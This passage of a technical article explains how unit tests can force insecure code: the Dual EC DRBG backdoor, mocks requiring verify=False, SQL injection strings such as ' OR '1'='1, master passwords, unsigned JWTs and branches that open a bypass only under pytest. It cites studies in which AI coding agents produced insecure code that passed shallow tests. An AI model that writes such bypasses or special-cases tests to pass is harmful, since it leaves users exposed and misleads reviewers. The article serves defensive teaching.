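The requirement to use particular points *P* and *Q* comes from an appendix to SP 800-90, not from Hall's 2009 document, which doesn't mention them. For applications that need FIPS 140-2 certification, the appendix states that "One of the following NIST approved curves with associated points shall be used." The standard's 2012 edition, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*, explains that "shall" marks a binding requirement. Bernstein and colleagues found the same rule in a June 2004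 draft of a banking standard that NIST developed in parallel with almost the same text. They also cite a 2013 edition of the validation document, which confirms that the Dual EC tests use only the approved curves and points.

The standard required specific points, and the test enforced that requirement. NIST would have had to change both to certify a product that used its own points. If NIST had removed only the clause requiring the specified points, such a product would still have failed the test because its outputs would not have matched the expected ones, and making only the test more flexible would have left the clause in place.

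Another part of the appendix explained how to generate new points verifiably at random. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a NIST presentation from December 2013, Kelsey recalls that the possible backdoor came up in a meeting of the banking standards group. The group kept the official points instead of replacing them with verifiably random ones, because at least one vendor had already implemented the originals. It allowed implementers to generate their own points, but as far as Kelsey knew, nobody did.

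The certification clause probably explains much of this. Vendors who needed the certificate could not use new points, and the others had little reason to choose Dual EC, which Bernstein and colleagues describe as thousands of times slower than the alternatives. The option of using new points therefore did not help anyone who needed a certified Dual EC generator, although NIST later presented it as a mitigation of the weakness.

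### OpenSSL's choice

The rule affected OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet uses. Steve Marquess, who managed its certification project, explained what happened in a December 2013 message to the OpenSSL mailing list. A sponsor had asked for all of SP 800-90A, NIST's new name for the standard, and the team knew that Dual EC had a dubious reputation. The standard was not entirely clear, so the team asked the accredited test laboratory whether it could choose its own points. The laboratory replied that the team had to use what Marquess calls the "compromised points".

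The code is consistent with this account. Henson's *Add support for Dual EC DRBG from SP800-90*, the change that introduced the generator, hard-codes *Q* for all three curves and cites the standard's appendix in a comment. It also adds self-tests for 12 combinations of curve and hash function, each with fixed inputs and expected output. A developer who later changed *Q* would have made OpenSSL's own tests fail, even before sending anything to a laboratory.

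OpenSSL's Dual EC code passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, counting later certifications and platforms, but it did not work in normal use. Outside test mode, the library must compare each block with the previous one and stop if they are equal, so it generates a first block only for comparison and discards it. When the caller supplied additional input, as OpenSSL did automatically, the code failed to update the state after discarding that block, so it produced the same block again and stopped with an error. The laboratory's tests required a special mode that discards nothing, because discarding the first block would have kept the output from matching the expected bits.

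Marquess concluded that nobody had used Dual EC in OpenSSL, since anyone who tried would have noticed the bug. OpenSSL had not made it the default generator. Bernstein and colleagues also found that the self-test always failed, but noted that some users may have quietly fixed the bug. OpenSSL decided to remove the code rather than repair it. Even a one-line correction would have required formal retesting, because certification applied only to the exact code the laboratory had examined.

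### A test that leaves the points open

A validation test could have checked the arithmetic without requiring official points. It only has to supply *P* and *Q* along with the other inputs. Assume that the toy `Generator` takes them as arguments and that the product's *Q* comes from a published phrase:

```python
def test_arithmetic(self):
    g = Generator(seed=4, p=10, q=7)
    g.next()
    self.assertEqual(g.next(), 15)

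def test_origin_of_q(self):
    self.assertEqual(Q, point_from_hash("a published phrase"))
```

The expected value 15 applies only to the points in the test, so it doesn't determine which points the product must use. The other test recomputes the product's *Q* by hashing the phrase. Obtaining *Q* this way doesn't reveal *d* if *P* was already fixed. If the designer could still choose *P*, they could restore the backdoor by picking a secret *d* and setting *P* to *d* times the hashed *Q*.

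Dual EC would be a poor generator even if its points had a known origin. According to Bernstein and colleagues, researchers showed in 2006, before NIST adopted the standard, that its output was measurably biased. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half the bits of each block instead of 16. On P-256, an attacker with *d* would then have to guess 128 bits, which is infeasible. A vendor who made this change would also have failed the official test, because the expected output included the bits that should have been dropped.

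### What is known about the backdoor

A suitable *d* exists for any choice of *P* and *Q* on these curves, because the number of points on each curve is prime. It is unclear whether anyone knows *d*. Shumow and Ferguson made no accusation and wrote only that they did not know how the designers had chosen *Q*.

Kelsey confirms in the 2013 presentation that the points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce an October 2004 email to Kelsey from Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop. Johnson wrote that *Q* was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key would be the secret that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that one could also generate *Q* in a way that avoided this, but that the NSA had rejected that method and barred him from discussing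 it publicly.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the NSA created the points with a known *d* and kept it, but nobody has published *d* or shown publicly that the agency used it. NIST wrote in 2007 that it had no evidence that anyone knew *d*. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different parameters. His explanation fits poorly with the certification rule, which denied certification to anyone who chose different parameters.

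Someone has very probably used the general method in practice, with a different *Q*. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that somebody had secretly altered its ScreenOS firewall software, and researchers found a replaced *Q* among the changes.

### Withdrawal

NIST kept Dual EC in the standard after Shumow and Ferguson's talk and acted only after the Snowden reports. On 10 September 2013 it reopened the standard for comment and advised against using the generator. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) reports that RSA Security gave its BSAFE customers the same advice on 19 September. In April 2014 NIST published a draft revision without Dual EC. It conceded that new parameters might have addressed the concern, but the public no longer had confidence in the algorithm. NIST planned no transition period and published the final revision in June 2015.

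The other three generators remain and are still tested the same way. *ACVP DRBG* (Vassilev, 2026) describes NIST's current protocol, in which a server sends test cases over the network and the vendor's software returns its answers.

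## Mocks and test servers that require unsafe calls

Unit tests usually replace the servers and databases that a program uses with mocks or small test servers, and either can force the code to make an unsafe request. This happens easily with programs that connect to web servers, because a single argument can turn off the connection's protection.

### What certificate verification checks

TLS encrypts the traffic between a program and a web server, which helps little if the computer at the other end belongs to an attacker. The server therefore identifies itself with a certificate, a file that links its name to its public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organization that checks who controls a name. As Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, the program has to check several things before it trusts the connection:

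- **Chain of trust:** The program has a list of root authorities that it trusts. One of them must have signed the server's certificate, directly or through intermediate authorities.
- **Expiry:** No certificate in this chain may have expired.
- **Host name:** The name in the certificate must match the name the program asked for.

A program that skips these checks accepts a certificate from anybody. An attacker who runs a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot or tampers with DNS (the system that translates names into network addresses) can divert the connection to their own computer. That computer decrypts everything, forwards it to the real server and sends back the replies, altered or not, undetected by either side. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and the program's weakness is CWE-295, improper certificate validation.

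In Requests, a popular Python library for web requests, the `verify` argument controls certificate checks. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, it is `True` by default and can also be the path to a file of trusted certificate authorities. With `verify=False`, the library accepts any certificate, even one that has expired or has the wrong name.

### An assertion that verification is off

The function below fetches an exchange rate, and its test uses a mock in place of `requests.get`:

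```python
URL = "https://rates.example/euro"

def exchange_rate():
    return requests.get(URL, verify=False).json()["rate"]

@patch("requests.get")
def test_rate(self, get):
    get.return_value.json.return_value = {"rate": 1.1}
    self.assertEqual(exchange_rate(), 1.1)
    get.assert_called_once_with(URL, verify=False)
```

The mock returns the rate 1.1 however the function calls it, so only the assertion on the test's last line requires the flaw. That assertion fails if a developer deletes `verify=False` from the function or replaces it with `verify=True` or a file of trusted authorities. The test strictly forces the flaw, because the function also has no inputs that would let it treat the test as a special case, and it can't add a verified call when the assertion allows only one call.

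Small changes to the test weaken the requirement for an unsafe call. For example, Python's `assert_called_with` checks only the most recent call, so a program could fetch the rate with verification, then repeat the request without it and ignore the second answer. The second request does little harm here, but an attacker could read any password it carried. If the function receives its HTTP client as an argument, the real application can also avoid the unverified request by passing in a wrapper that ignores `verify=False` and always verifies.

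Such an assertion, like many pinned outputs, can be copied from the code it tests. For example, a developer may turn off verification to reach a test server, then later paste the call from the finished code into the test with its unsafe argument. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parts of a test that set up and check mocks are tightly coupled to the code they test. Coding agents may make such copying more common. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) from 2025. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study did not examine which arguments the tests expected, so it doesn't show how often they were unsafe.

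Assertions on calls also have good uses. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a payment program may try to authorize a charge up to three times, but may retry only after a timeout. The mock times out once and then accepts the charge. A faulty program that makes a third attempt still returns the right result, and only the assertion that there were exactly two calls exposes the fault. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025), which analysed 4,652 test cases from 11 Java projects, found such assertions mostly on particular kinds of call, including calls to external resources. Calls that need certificate verification are of this kind.

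A mock can also restrict how code calls a function without using an assertion. Tests in an Entr'ouvert software project replaced `requests.get` with a function that accepted exactly two arguments, an address and `verify`. The tested code would have crashed if it left out `verify` and relied on the safe default, though it would have passed if it set `verify` to `True`. The developers later changed the replacement to accept any arguments.

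If a test of `exchange_rate` has to inspect the call, it can rule out the unsafe setting and leave the rest open:

```python
for call in get.call_args_list:
    self.assertTrue(call.kwargs.get("verify", True))
```

This accepts the default, an explicit `True` and a file of trusted authorities. It is also consistent with CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation*, an automatic code scanning rule that reports `verify=False` as an error. A project could not satisfy both that rule and the original assertion.

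### A server with a self-signed certificate

A test can use a real connection instead of a mock. `RateServer` below is a small web server on the same machine, and `exchange_rate` now takes the address as an argument:

```python
def exchange_rate(url):
    return requests.get(url).json()["rate"]

def test_rate(self):
    with RateServer("self-signed.pem", rate=1.1) as url:
        self.assertEqual(exchange_rate(url), 1.1)
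```

The test server's certificate is self-signed, meaning its owner signed it with the certificate's own key instead of having an authority sign it. Requests doesn't find the signer on its list of trusted authorities, so it raises an `SSLError`. Adding `verify=False` makes the test pass, and a developer in a hurry may not look for a safer fix.

But this test says nothing about how the program should call `requests.get`, so secure code can pass if it learns that it may trust the certificate. A self-signed certificate acts as its own authority, and the test can put it on the list of trusted authorities through an environment variable, a setting outside the program:

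```python
@patch.dict("os.environ", REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE="self-signed.pem")
```

With this line above `test_rate`, the secure function passes unchanged. The insecure one also passes, so the test no longer requires the flaw but doesn't detect it either. However, Requests ignores the variable when a program prepares a request object first and sends it later, unless the program merges in the environment's settings itself. Without that merge, secure code still fails the test, and its developer could easily conclude that the test server needs verification turned off.

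### When secure code cannot pass

Unless the program receives the authority through the environment variable or some other way, it has no legitimate basis for trusting the server. If the certificate is always the same file, a developer could build it into the program as a trusted authority, but this is a poor idea in an open-source project because the server's private key is in the test folder with the certificate. If the certificate is allowed to sign others, anyone who downloads the key can impersonate any website to the program.

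If the server creates a new certificate for each run and keeps it to itself, the program can't tell the server from an attacker, and every program that passes has to accept an unknown certificate during the test. The least harmful one makes an exception for the local machine:

```python
local = urlparse(url).hostname == "localhost"
return requests.get(url, verify=not local).json()["rate"]
```

Traffic to `localhost` never leaves the computer, so a hotspot can't divert it. A check for `localhost` has to compare the whole host name, because an attacker can set up `localhost.attacker.example`, which also starts with `localhost`.

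A test can supply its own certificate authority and still fail because the host name doesn't match the certificate. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, writes in a 2025 blog post, *disabling cert checks*, that this commonly happens when developers use the production site's certificate on a development server and connect to it under another name. Switching off only the name check, while still verifying the chain of trust, removes the error but protects very little. Anybody who owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it, and the program would accept that certificate from a server posing as the real one. A better test sets the name the program should expect, or uses a certificate issued for the name it connects to.

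Supplying the authority doesn't help with an expired certificate either. An expiry can turn a harmless test into a harmful one without anyone editing it. Suppose a developer creates a certificate valid for one year, stores it with the tests and supplies it as a trusted authority. Secure code passes until the certificate expires and then fails, while code with `verify=False` still passes. Renewing the certificate fixes the test.

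A program can sometimes pass these tests securely by pinning, which means accepting only a certificate with a particular hash. If the program checks only the hash, the certificate's authority, name and dates don't matter. Pinning works only if the developer knows the test certificate in advance, and the hash needs updating whenever the real server changes its certificate. Stenberg calls pinning generally more fragile than the usual checks. Few developers would choose it just to pass a test, so in practice a fixed certificate that is expired or has the wrong name still forces them to introduce the flaw.

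Expired certificates belong in some tests. Supermodel Tools reproduces one such test from the Requests library's own test suite. A local server presents an expired certificate, and the test expects a call with `verify=False` to succeed and an ordinary call to raise an `SSLError`. Both settings need testing because the library offers both, and a version that never verified certificates would fail the test.

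### Do tests lead developers to switch verification off?

Georgiev and colleagues set up a server and diverted many programs' connections to it. The server presented a self-signed certificate with the right name, another with a wrong name, and a genuine certificate for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. The programs that accepted at least one of them included Amazon's Java library for its cloud service, several PayPal payment libraries and the Android app of the US bank Chase.

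The researchers report that testing was one cause: developers switched verification off to test with self-signed certificates and forgot to switch it back on for the released version. They suspected something similar in the Chase app, where the function that should have checked the certificate returned without checking it. *Danger is My Middle Name* (2015), a study of Android apps, also suggests forgotten test settings as a possible reason many apps accepted self-signed certificates.

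However, the 2012 paper puts most of the blame on confusing libraries. In curl, for instance, the setting for the host name check was a number, and the safe value was 2. Programmers at Amazon and PayPal set it to `true`, which counted as 1 and switched the check off. The paper also says that proper unit testing should have caught most of the vulnerabilities, since much of the software had obviously never been tested with a certificate other than the intended server's. Missing tests seem to have done more damage than bad ones, since none of the paper's cases documents a unit test that required verification to be off.

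Stenberg disagrees about the libraries. Curl has verified certificates by default since 2002, and after the paper appeared, its developers first made the value 1 an error and later gave it the same meaning as 2. Yet when he searched the code-hosting site GitHub in February 2025 for one common way of switching off curl's verification, he found about 140,000 matching repositories. A variant gave another 153,000 matches. Some are harmless, for example because the program switches verification off only under certain conditions, but in a quick look he saw many genuine cases. He also lists three vulnerabilities published in 2024 that had this cause, in Google's Nest devices, the document library TCPDF and the office software Collabora Online.

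His search partly supports him, because it matched code that explicitly sets the check to `FALSE` or 0, which a programmer doesn't do by misreading `true`. It can't show why programmers did so, and a test server is only one possible reason. Stenberg says verification also fails because of outdated lists of authorities, wrong clocks and company networks that intercept traffic. The Requests documentation warns that `verify=False` exposes a program to man-in-the-middle attacks, but it probably doesn't help by adding that the setting "may be useful during local development or testing".

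### A temporary test authority

Georgiev and colleagues advise developers to leave the verification code alone and to give the program a temporary list of trusted authorities for the test. The Python package trustme makes this easy. It creates a certificate authority that nobody trusts by default and issues certificates from it. In the following test, `RateServer` takes these certificates directly:

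```python
def exchange_rate(url, trusted=True):
    return requests.get(url, verify=trusted).json()["rate"]

def test_certificates(self):
    ca = trustme.CA()
    good = ca.issue_cert("localhost")
    bad = [trustme.CA().issue_cert("localhost"),   # unknown authority
           ca.issue_cert("other.example"),         # wrong name
           ca.issue_cert("localhost",              # expired
                         not_after=datetime(2020, 1, 1))]
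    with ca.cert_pem.tempfile() as trusted:
        with RateServer(good, rate=1.1) as url:
            self.assertEqual(exchange_rate(url, trusted), 1.1)
        for cert in bad:
            with RateServer(cert, rate=1.1) as url:
                with self.assertRaises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
                    exchange_rate(url, trusted)
```

The good certificate is there to test the feature, but a program that uses `verify=False` would also pass with it. That program fails with the three bad certificates, because it returns a rate where the test expects an error. A program that checks the chain but not the name fails with the second bad certificate. The test could also call `exchange_rate(url)` on the good server without `trusted` and expect an error, because the production setting shouldn't trust the test's certificate authority.

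*Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that tries to load pages from public servers with deliberately bad certificates and reports a pass only if the browser refuses the connection. On some company networks, a proxy replaces the bad certificate with one the browser trusts, so the test can fail even if the browser would have rejected the original. Running the server on the test machine avoids this problem.

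### A database that expects one exact string

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL, and a mock database can require an unsafe query in the same way that a mock HTTP client can require an unsafe request:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"
                      + name + "'").fetchall()

def test_find(self):
    db = Mock()
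    find_user(db, "anna")
    db.execute.assert_called_once_with(
        "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna'")
```

The function inserts the name into the command. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, and gets the whole table. This is SQL injection, CWE-89. The usual protection is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never reads the name as part of the command:

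```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

It fails the test, because the mock receives two arguments instead of one complete string.

A secure program can still pass by escaping the name, which means doubling every quotation mark in it before inserting it. `anna` contains no quotation marks, so the string comes out as expected. The test therefore rules out the best protection and leaves protection that is easier to get wrong. Doubling quotation marks is enough in SQLite, a small database that comes with Python. But MySQL by default also treats a backslash before a quotation mark as an escape, so an attacker can defeat the same function there with a backslash followed by a quotation mark.

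Now suppose the test uses the name `O'Brien` and expects this string:

```python
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'O'Brien'"
```

Correct escaping produces `'O''Brien'` and fails the test. The natural way to pass is to insert the name unchanged, which makes the program vulnerable. A real database would read the name as ending after the `O` and report a syntax error, but a mock accepts any text. A contrived program could pass by sending the broken query for `O'Brien` alone and escaping every other name, so the test forces the flaw in practice, though not strictly. If the test had used `' OR '1'='1` as the name, even a program with that single exception would be vulnerable, because an attacker could type exactly that text.

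A test with a real database can check what the function finds and ignore how it asks:

```python
def test_find(self):
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (name TEXT)")
    db.executemany("INSERT INTO users VALUES (?)",
                   [("anna",), ("O'Brien",)])
    self.assertEqual(find_user(db, "O'Brien"), [("O'Brien",)])
    self.assertEqual(find_user(db, "' OR '1'='1"), [])
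```

The vulnerable function crashes on the first assertion and would return both users on the second. The parameterized query and correct escaping both pass. Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter from Google's book on software engineering, likewise recommends real implementations over stand-ins in many cases, mainly because misused stand-ins make tests brittle and less effective. *Test state, not interactions*, a blog post that draws on the same book, argues that a test should check what a system returns or stores, and that an in-memory stand-in for the real storage is good enough. For SQL injection, whether a stand-in is good enough depends on the database. If the application runs on MySQL, the test should too, because a function that only doubles quotation marks will pass in SQLite but remain vulnerable in production.

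## Tests that require built-in passwords and authentication bypasses

The last database test above inserted its users before it searched for them. A login test that leaves out this step can force the code to supply the account itself. In this example, `users` maps each name to a stored password hash, and `hash_password` and `verify_password` are the functions from the earlier test of password storage:

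```python
def log_in(users, name, password):
    stored = users.get(name)
    return stored is not None and verify_password(password, stored)

def test_login(self):
    users = {"anna": hash_password("blue teapot")}
    self.assertTrue(log_in(users, "anna", "blue teapot"))
```

The password in the test is harmless. Anna's account exists only in the dictionary that the test creates, so nobody can use it on the live site. Now suppose the dictionary is empty:

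```python
def test_login(self):
    self.assertTrue(log_in({}, "anna", "blue teapot"))
```

The secure function finds no account and returns `False`. A program that passes has to accept a password that belongs to no account, and the natural way is to write it into the function:

```python
    if name == "anna" and password == "blue teapot":
        return True
```

This is CWE-798, use of hard-coded credentials. Anyone who has read the code or the test can log in as Anna on every installation, and changing the password in the database doesn't stop them.

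A developer can write the second test by accident. The *Testing tools* page in the documentation for Django, a Python web framework, explains that tests run on a separate database that contains no users by default, so accounts from the real site don't work there. If a developer copies a working name and password into a test, the test fails. The right repair is to create the account in the fixture with Django's `create_user()`, not to add it to the program.

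A test's fixture may be in a different file from its assertion. In one of Django's examples, the test loads a data file called `user-data.json`, then types the name `myuser` and the password `secret` into a login page. A reviewer has to open that file to find out whether the account comes from there.

A safer test creates a new password for each run and also checks that the function refuses bad logins:

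```python
def test_login(self):
    password, wrong = secrets.token_hex(16), secrets.token_hex(16)
    users = {"anna": hash_password(password)}
    self.assertTrue(log_in(users, "anna", password))
    self.assertFalse(log_in(users, "anna", wrong))
    self.assertFalse(log_in(users, "anna", ""))
    self.assertFalse(log_in({}, "anna", password))
```

A program that accepts only a built-in password fails the first assertion, because that password would have to match 128 random bits. A program that lets everyone in passes that assertion but fails the others. Many real tests lack such negative checks. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) confirmed 170 cases in which AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini produced insecure code that passed the functional checks. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from a user's input.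 The agent kept the dangerous call, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

### Master passwords

A master password opens every account. The next test requires one:

```python
def test_support_login(self):
    users = {name: hash_password(secrets.token_hex(16))
             for name in ["anna", "ben"]}
    for name in users:
        self.assertTrue(log_in(users, name, "open-sesame"))
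```

Each user has a random password, so `open-sesame` cannot be the right one for either. A secure login function refuses every password that doesn't belong to the account, but this test requires the function to accept one. No program can both pass the test and be secure, so *P(T)* ∩ *S* is empty.

The flaw is strictly forced because special-casing the test creates the backdoor. The line `if password == "open-sesame": return True` gives an attacker a working password, and one is enough. With the pinned MD5 digest, an exception for one password was of little use to an attacker.

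A programmer could store only a salted hash of the master password to hide it from people who read the code. The test still contains the password in plain text, so this helps only if the test stays secret too.

Companies sometimes have a good reason for wanting such a feature, for example because support staff need to see what a customer sees. They can give each employee a separate account with permission to open others. In the following test, the first name is that of an employee or user who has already logged in:

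```python
def test_support_login(self):
    roles = {"sam": "support", "anna": "member", "ben": "member"}
    log = Mock()
    self.assertEqual(open_account(roles, "sam", "anna", log), "anna")
    log.assert_called_once_with("sam opened anna")
    with self.assertRaises(PermissionError):
        open_account(roles, "ben", "anna", log)
```

The company can withdraw Sam's access without changing the program, and the log shows who opened which account.

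### Unsigned tokens

The session tokens in the earlier examples were random strings that the server had to store. Many sites instead use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain the user's identity. A JWT has a header that names a signature method, a set of claims such as the user's name, and a signature that the server computes with a secret key. Anyone can write a token with Anna's name in it, but they can't produce a valid signature without the key.

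The format also allows the method `none`, with an empty signature. The test below, which uses the Python library PyJWT, requires the program to accept such a token:

```python
def user_from(token, key):
    return jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])["sub"]

def test_token(self):
    key = secrets.token_hex(32)
    token = jwt.encode({"sub": "anna"}, None, algorithm="none")
    self.assertEqual(user_from(token, key), "anna")
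```

The secure function raises an error because it accepts only the signature method HS256. The quickest way to pass the test is to switch off the signature check (CWE-347, improper verification of a cryptographic signature), which lets anyone log in as any user. A contrived program could exempt only this token from the check, but anyone could still use that token to log in as Anna.

Unsigned tokens are common in test environments. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, offers an emulator that replaces its login service during tests and issues unsigned tokens. Firebase's server library accepts them if the environment variable `FIREBASE_AUTH_EMULATOR_HOST` is set, and Google tells developers in the documentation not to set it in production. Without a signature, the library can't distinguish an emulator token from one an attacker wrote. Floci's documentation describes emulator tokens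 of the same kind, with the method `none` and an empty signature.

Programs that don't support the emulator reject its tokens, and developers may then want to weaken the programs' security. Lightrun's *Allow unsigned (alg: none) JWT tokens* reproduces a request to the developers of Hasura, a server that gives apps access to databases. The requester was using the Firebase emulator, whose tokens Hasura rejected as invalid. Accepting them would have made local development easier, but a production installation with the same setting would have had no working login check.

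The test can sign its own tokens with a temporary key instead:

```python
def test_token(self):
    key, other = secrets.token_hex(32), secrets.token_hex(32)
    claims = {"sub": "anna"}
    good = jwt.encode(claims, key, algorithm="HS256")
    self.assertEqual(user_from(good, key), "anna")
    for bad in [jwt.encode(claims, other, algorithm="HS256"),
                jwt.encode(claims, None, algorithm="none")]:
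        with self.assertRaises(jwt.InvalidTokenError):
            user_from(bad, key)
```

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35304 · Npm · Flowise* describes a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. If the operator set no signing secrets, the program used weak ones from its source code, which an attacker could use to forge a token for any user. A test requires this flaw if it checks that the program accepts a ready-made token signed with the built-in secret. A test that only starts the program without a secret and then logs in doesn't require it, because the program could also pass by generating a random secret when it starts.

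### Administrative calls without a role check

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization determines what that user may do. A test can require a program to skip the second check:

```python
def test_delete(self):
    roles = {"anna": "member", "ben": "member"}
    delete_user(roles, caller="anna", target="ben")
    self.assertNotIn("ben", roles)
```

If only administrators may delete accounts, every program that passes this test has the weakness CWE-862, missing authorization. As with the login test, the problem depends on the fixture, and changing Anna's role to `admin` would make the test harmless. A reviewer also has to know the site's rules before calling the test unsafe, because the original would be correct for a small group whose members may all delete one another's accounts.

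Flaws of this type are common in real software. Akaoma's *CVE-2026-28216 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) describes one in Hoppscotch, a tool for developing web interfaces, where any logged-in user could read, change or delete another user's personal environment. If a program doesn't check who the caller is at all, the weakness is CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 5,084 vulnerabilities to CWE-306. According to GCVE, one from September 2026 let a caller who had not logged in to the program Covenant obtain a signed token that gave access to its entire operator interface.

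A test of `delete_user` should try both roles:

```python
def test_delete(self):
    roles = {"anna": "admin", "ben": "member", "carl": "member"}
    with self.assertRaises(PermissionError):
        delete_user(roles, caller="ben", target="carl")
    self.assertIn("carl", roles)
    delete_user(roles, caller="anna", target="carl")
    self.assertNotIn("carl", roles)
```

The assertion in the middle catches a program that deletes the account first and checks the role afterwards.

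### Code that recognises a test run

A programmer who must pass the master password test but doesn't want a backdoor on the live site has one way out, which is to open it only during tests. The testing tool pytest makes this easy because it sets an environment variable, `PYTEST_VERSION`, while it runs:

```python
def log_in(users, name, password):
    if "PYTEST_VERSION" in os.environ and password == "open-sesame":
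        return True
    stored = users.get(name)
    return stored is not None and verify_password(password, stored)
```

pytest's *Basic patterns and examples* documents the variable but says that it is usually a bad idea for a program to behave differently under test. A program could also recognise the fixture, for instance by accepting `open-sesame` only when the site has exactly two users called `anna` and `ben`. In both cases the flaw remains strictly forced, because during the test the function accepts a password that it should refuse.

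This is better than a master password that always works, but the released program still contains a login bypass behind a single condition. Its safety depends on who can make that condition true. An outsider usually can't set an environment variable on the server, but an administrator may set one by mistake, such as by copying a test machine's configuration. If the condition depends on part of the request, such as a header, any visitor can meet it. Safari Books Online's *Avoid Test Code in Production*, an excerpt from the book *Quality Code*, also begins its criticism of such branches with the question of how the program sets its `testing` flag.

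The branch also weakens the tests. Test Smell Catalog's *Test Hook* describes a web application that requires a login everywhere except in the test environment. Its tests never run the login check, so a developer could delete the check and every test would still pass. Removing the branch from the release build keeps the bypass away from users, but the tests then run on a different program from the one the developers ship.

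If a team can't get rid of the branch at once, it can at least test that the bypass is closed outside test runs:

```python
def test_bypass_is_closed(self):
    users = {"anna": hash_password(secrets.token_hex(16))}
    with patch.dict("os.environ"):
        os.environ.pop("PYTEST_VERSION", None)
        self.assertFalse(log_in(users, "anna", "open-sesame"))
```

This test temporarily removes the variable and checks that the function refuses the master password. Only programs that distinguish between the variable being present and absent can pass both this test and the original, so it's a stopgap.

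The better solution is to put the shortcut in the testing library, so that the application needs no special branch for tests. Django's test client has a `force_login()` method that marks a user as logged in without a password, for tests in which the login itself doesn't matter. Spring Security, a library for Java applications, can supply a simulated user to a test. At least one test should still use the real login, because `force_login()` skips it and also works for users whose accounts are inactive.

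### Triggers that appear in the test

A backdoor's trigger is the input that opens it. A test that requires a backdoor must contain the trigger or compute it. A reviewer who sees `open-sesame` in the test can search the program for it and remove both the backdoor and the test. An attacker who gets the test file also gets the trigger. If no test contains or computes the trigger, the tests may permit the backdoor but don't require it, because the same program would pass without it.

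Hiding the master password test from the programmer doesn't make it safer, because a programmer who has to pass it without knowing the password can hardly do so except by writing code that accepts every password.

Secrets often go unnoticed even when they are visible to reviewers. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala used two language models to search configuration files, shell scripts and similar files in 4,022 pull requests (proposed code changes) involving AI coding agents. They then classified 272 suspected secrets, of which only 74 were genuine. Reviewers and security tools had flagged only 14 of those 74. Humans had introduced 67.6% of the genuine secrets, and agents had introduced the rest. The study didn't focus on unit tests, where made-up passwords are normal and a real one is probably even easier to overlook.

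### Development credentials in released products

In July 2025 Cisco disclosed that its Unified Communications Manager, which runs company telephone systems, contained a fixed password for root, the account with full control of the machine. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-20309* (2025), the credentials were "reserved for use during development", and customers could not change or delete them. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as CWE-798 (use of hard-coded credentials) in its *CVE-2025-20309* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Cisco Warns of Hardcoded Credentials in Enterprise Software* reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and that Cisco released patches.

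A 2026 case resembles the accepted unsigned token more closely. In the open-source Java platform yudao-cloud, the function that checks each request's token also accepts a debugging "mock token" that simply contains a user's number. 9str0il reported in *Submit #806493* that this let attackers impersonate any user and that the code didn't check which environment it was running in. GCVE (2026) lists versions up to 3.8.0 as affected and says a working exploit is public.

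The vendor disagrees that the code needs repair, and it added instructions for operators instead of patching the login code. In a statement that GCVE quotes, it calls the mock token "an explicit development feature" and says that operators must switch off the setting `mock-enable` in production. Changing the secret used for mock tokens isn't enough. Every installation still contains the bypass, but if the vendor's account is right, only those where operators left the setting on are open to attack.

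Apache Linkis, which connects applications to data-processing systems, has a similar switch. Apache Linkis' *Password-Free* describes a test mode in which the filter that normally checks logins assigns a preset user to a request. The mode is off by default and writes to the log when it admits someone, so a careful operator might notice that it is on.

In these cases, bypasses from development reached released software, but none of the sources attributes one to a unit test. Tests could still help keep such a bypass in place. If a test suite logs in with the development password, removing that password makes the tests fail, and a developer who doesn't know the password's history may put it back.

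## Time limits and dangerous inputs that must be accepted

A test with a time limit can require a login function to hash passwords too quickly, which protects users poorly even if the function has no bypass. Other tests require a program to accept an input it should refuse, such as the path of a private file.

### Why password hashing is slow

bcrypt and Argon2id are deliberately slow, to make a thief's guesses expensive, and they let the developer choose how slow. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US guidelines on digital identity, this cost factor should be as high as practical without hurting the site's own performance, and it should rise as computers get faster.

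In bcrypt the cost factor is a whole number, and adding 1 doubles the time per hash. The function below uses 12, and the test allows one second for 100 hashes:

```python
def hash_password(password, cost=12):
    salt = bcrypt.gensalt(cost)
    return bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), salt).decode()

def test_speed(self):
    start = time.process_time()
    for _ in range(100):
        hash_password(secrets.token_hex(8))
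    self.assertLess(time.process_time() - start, 1)
```

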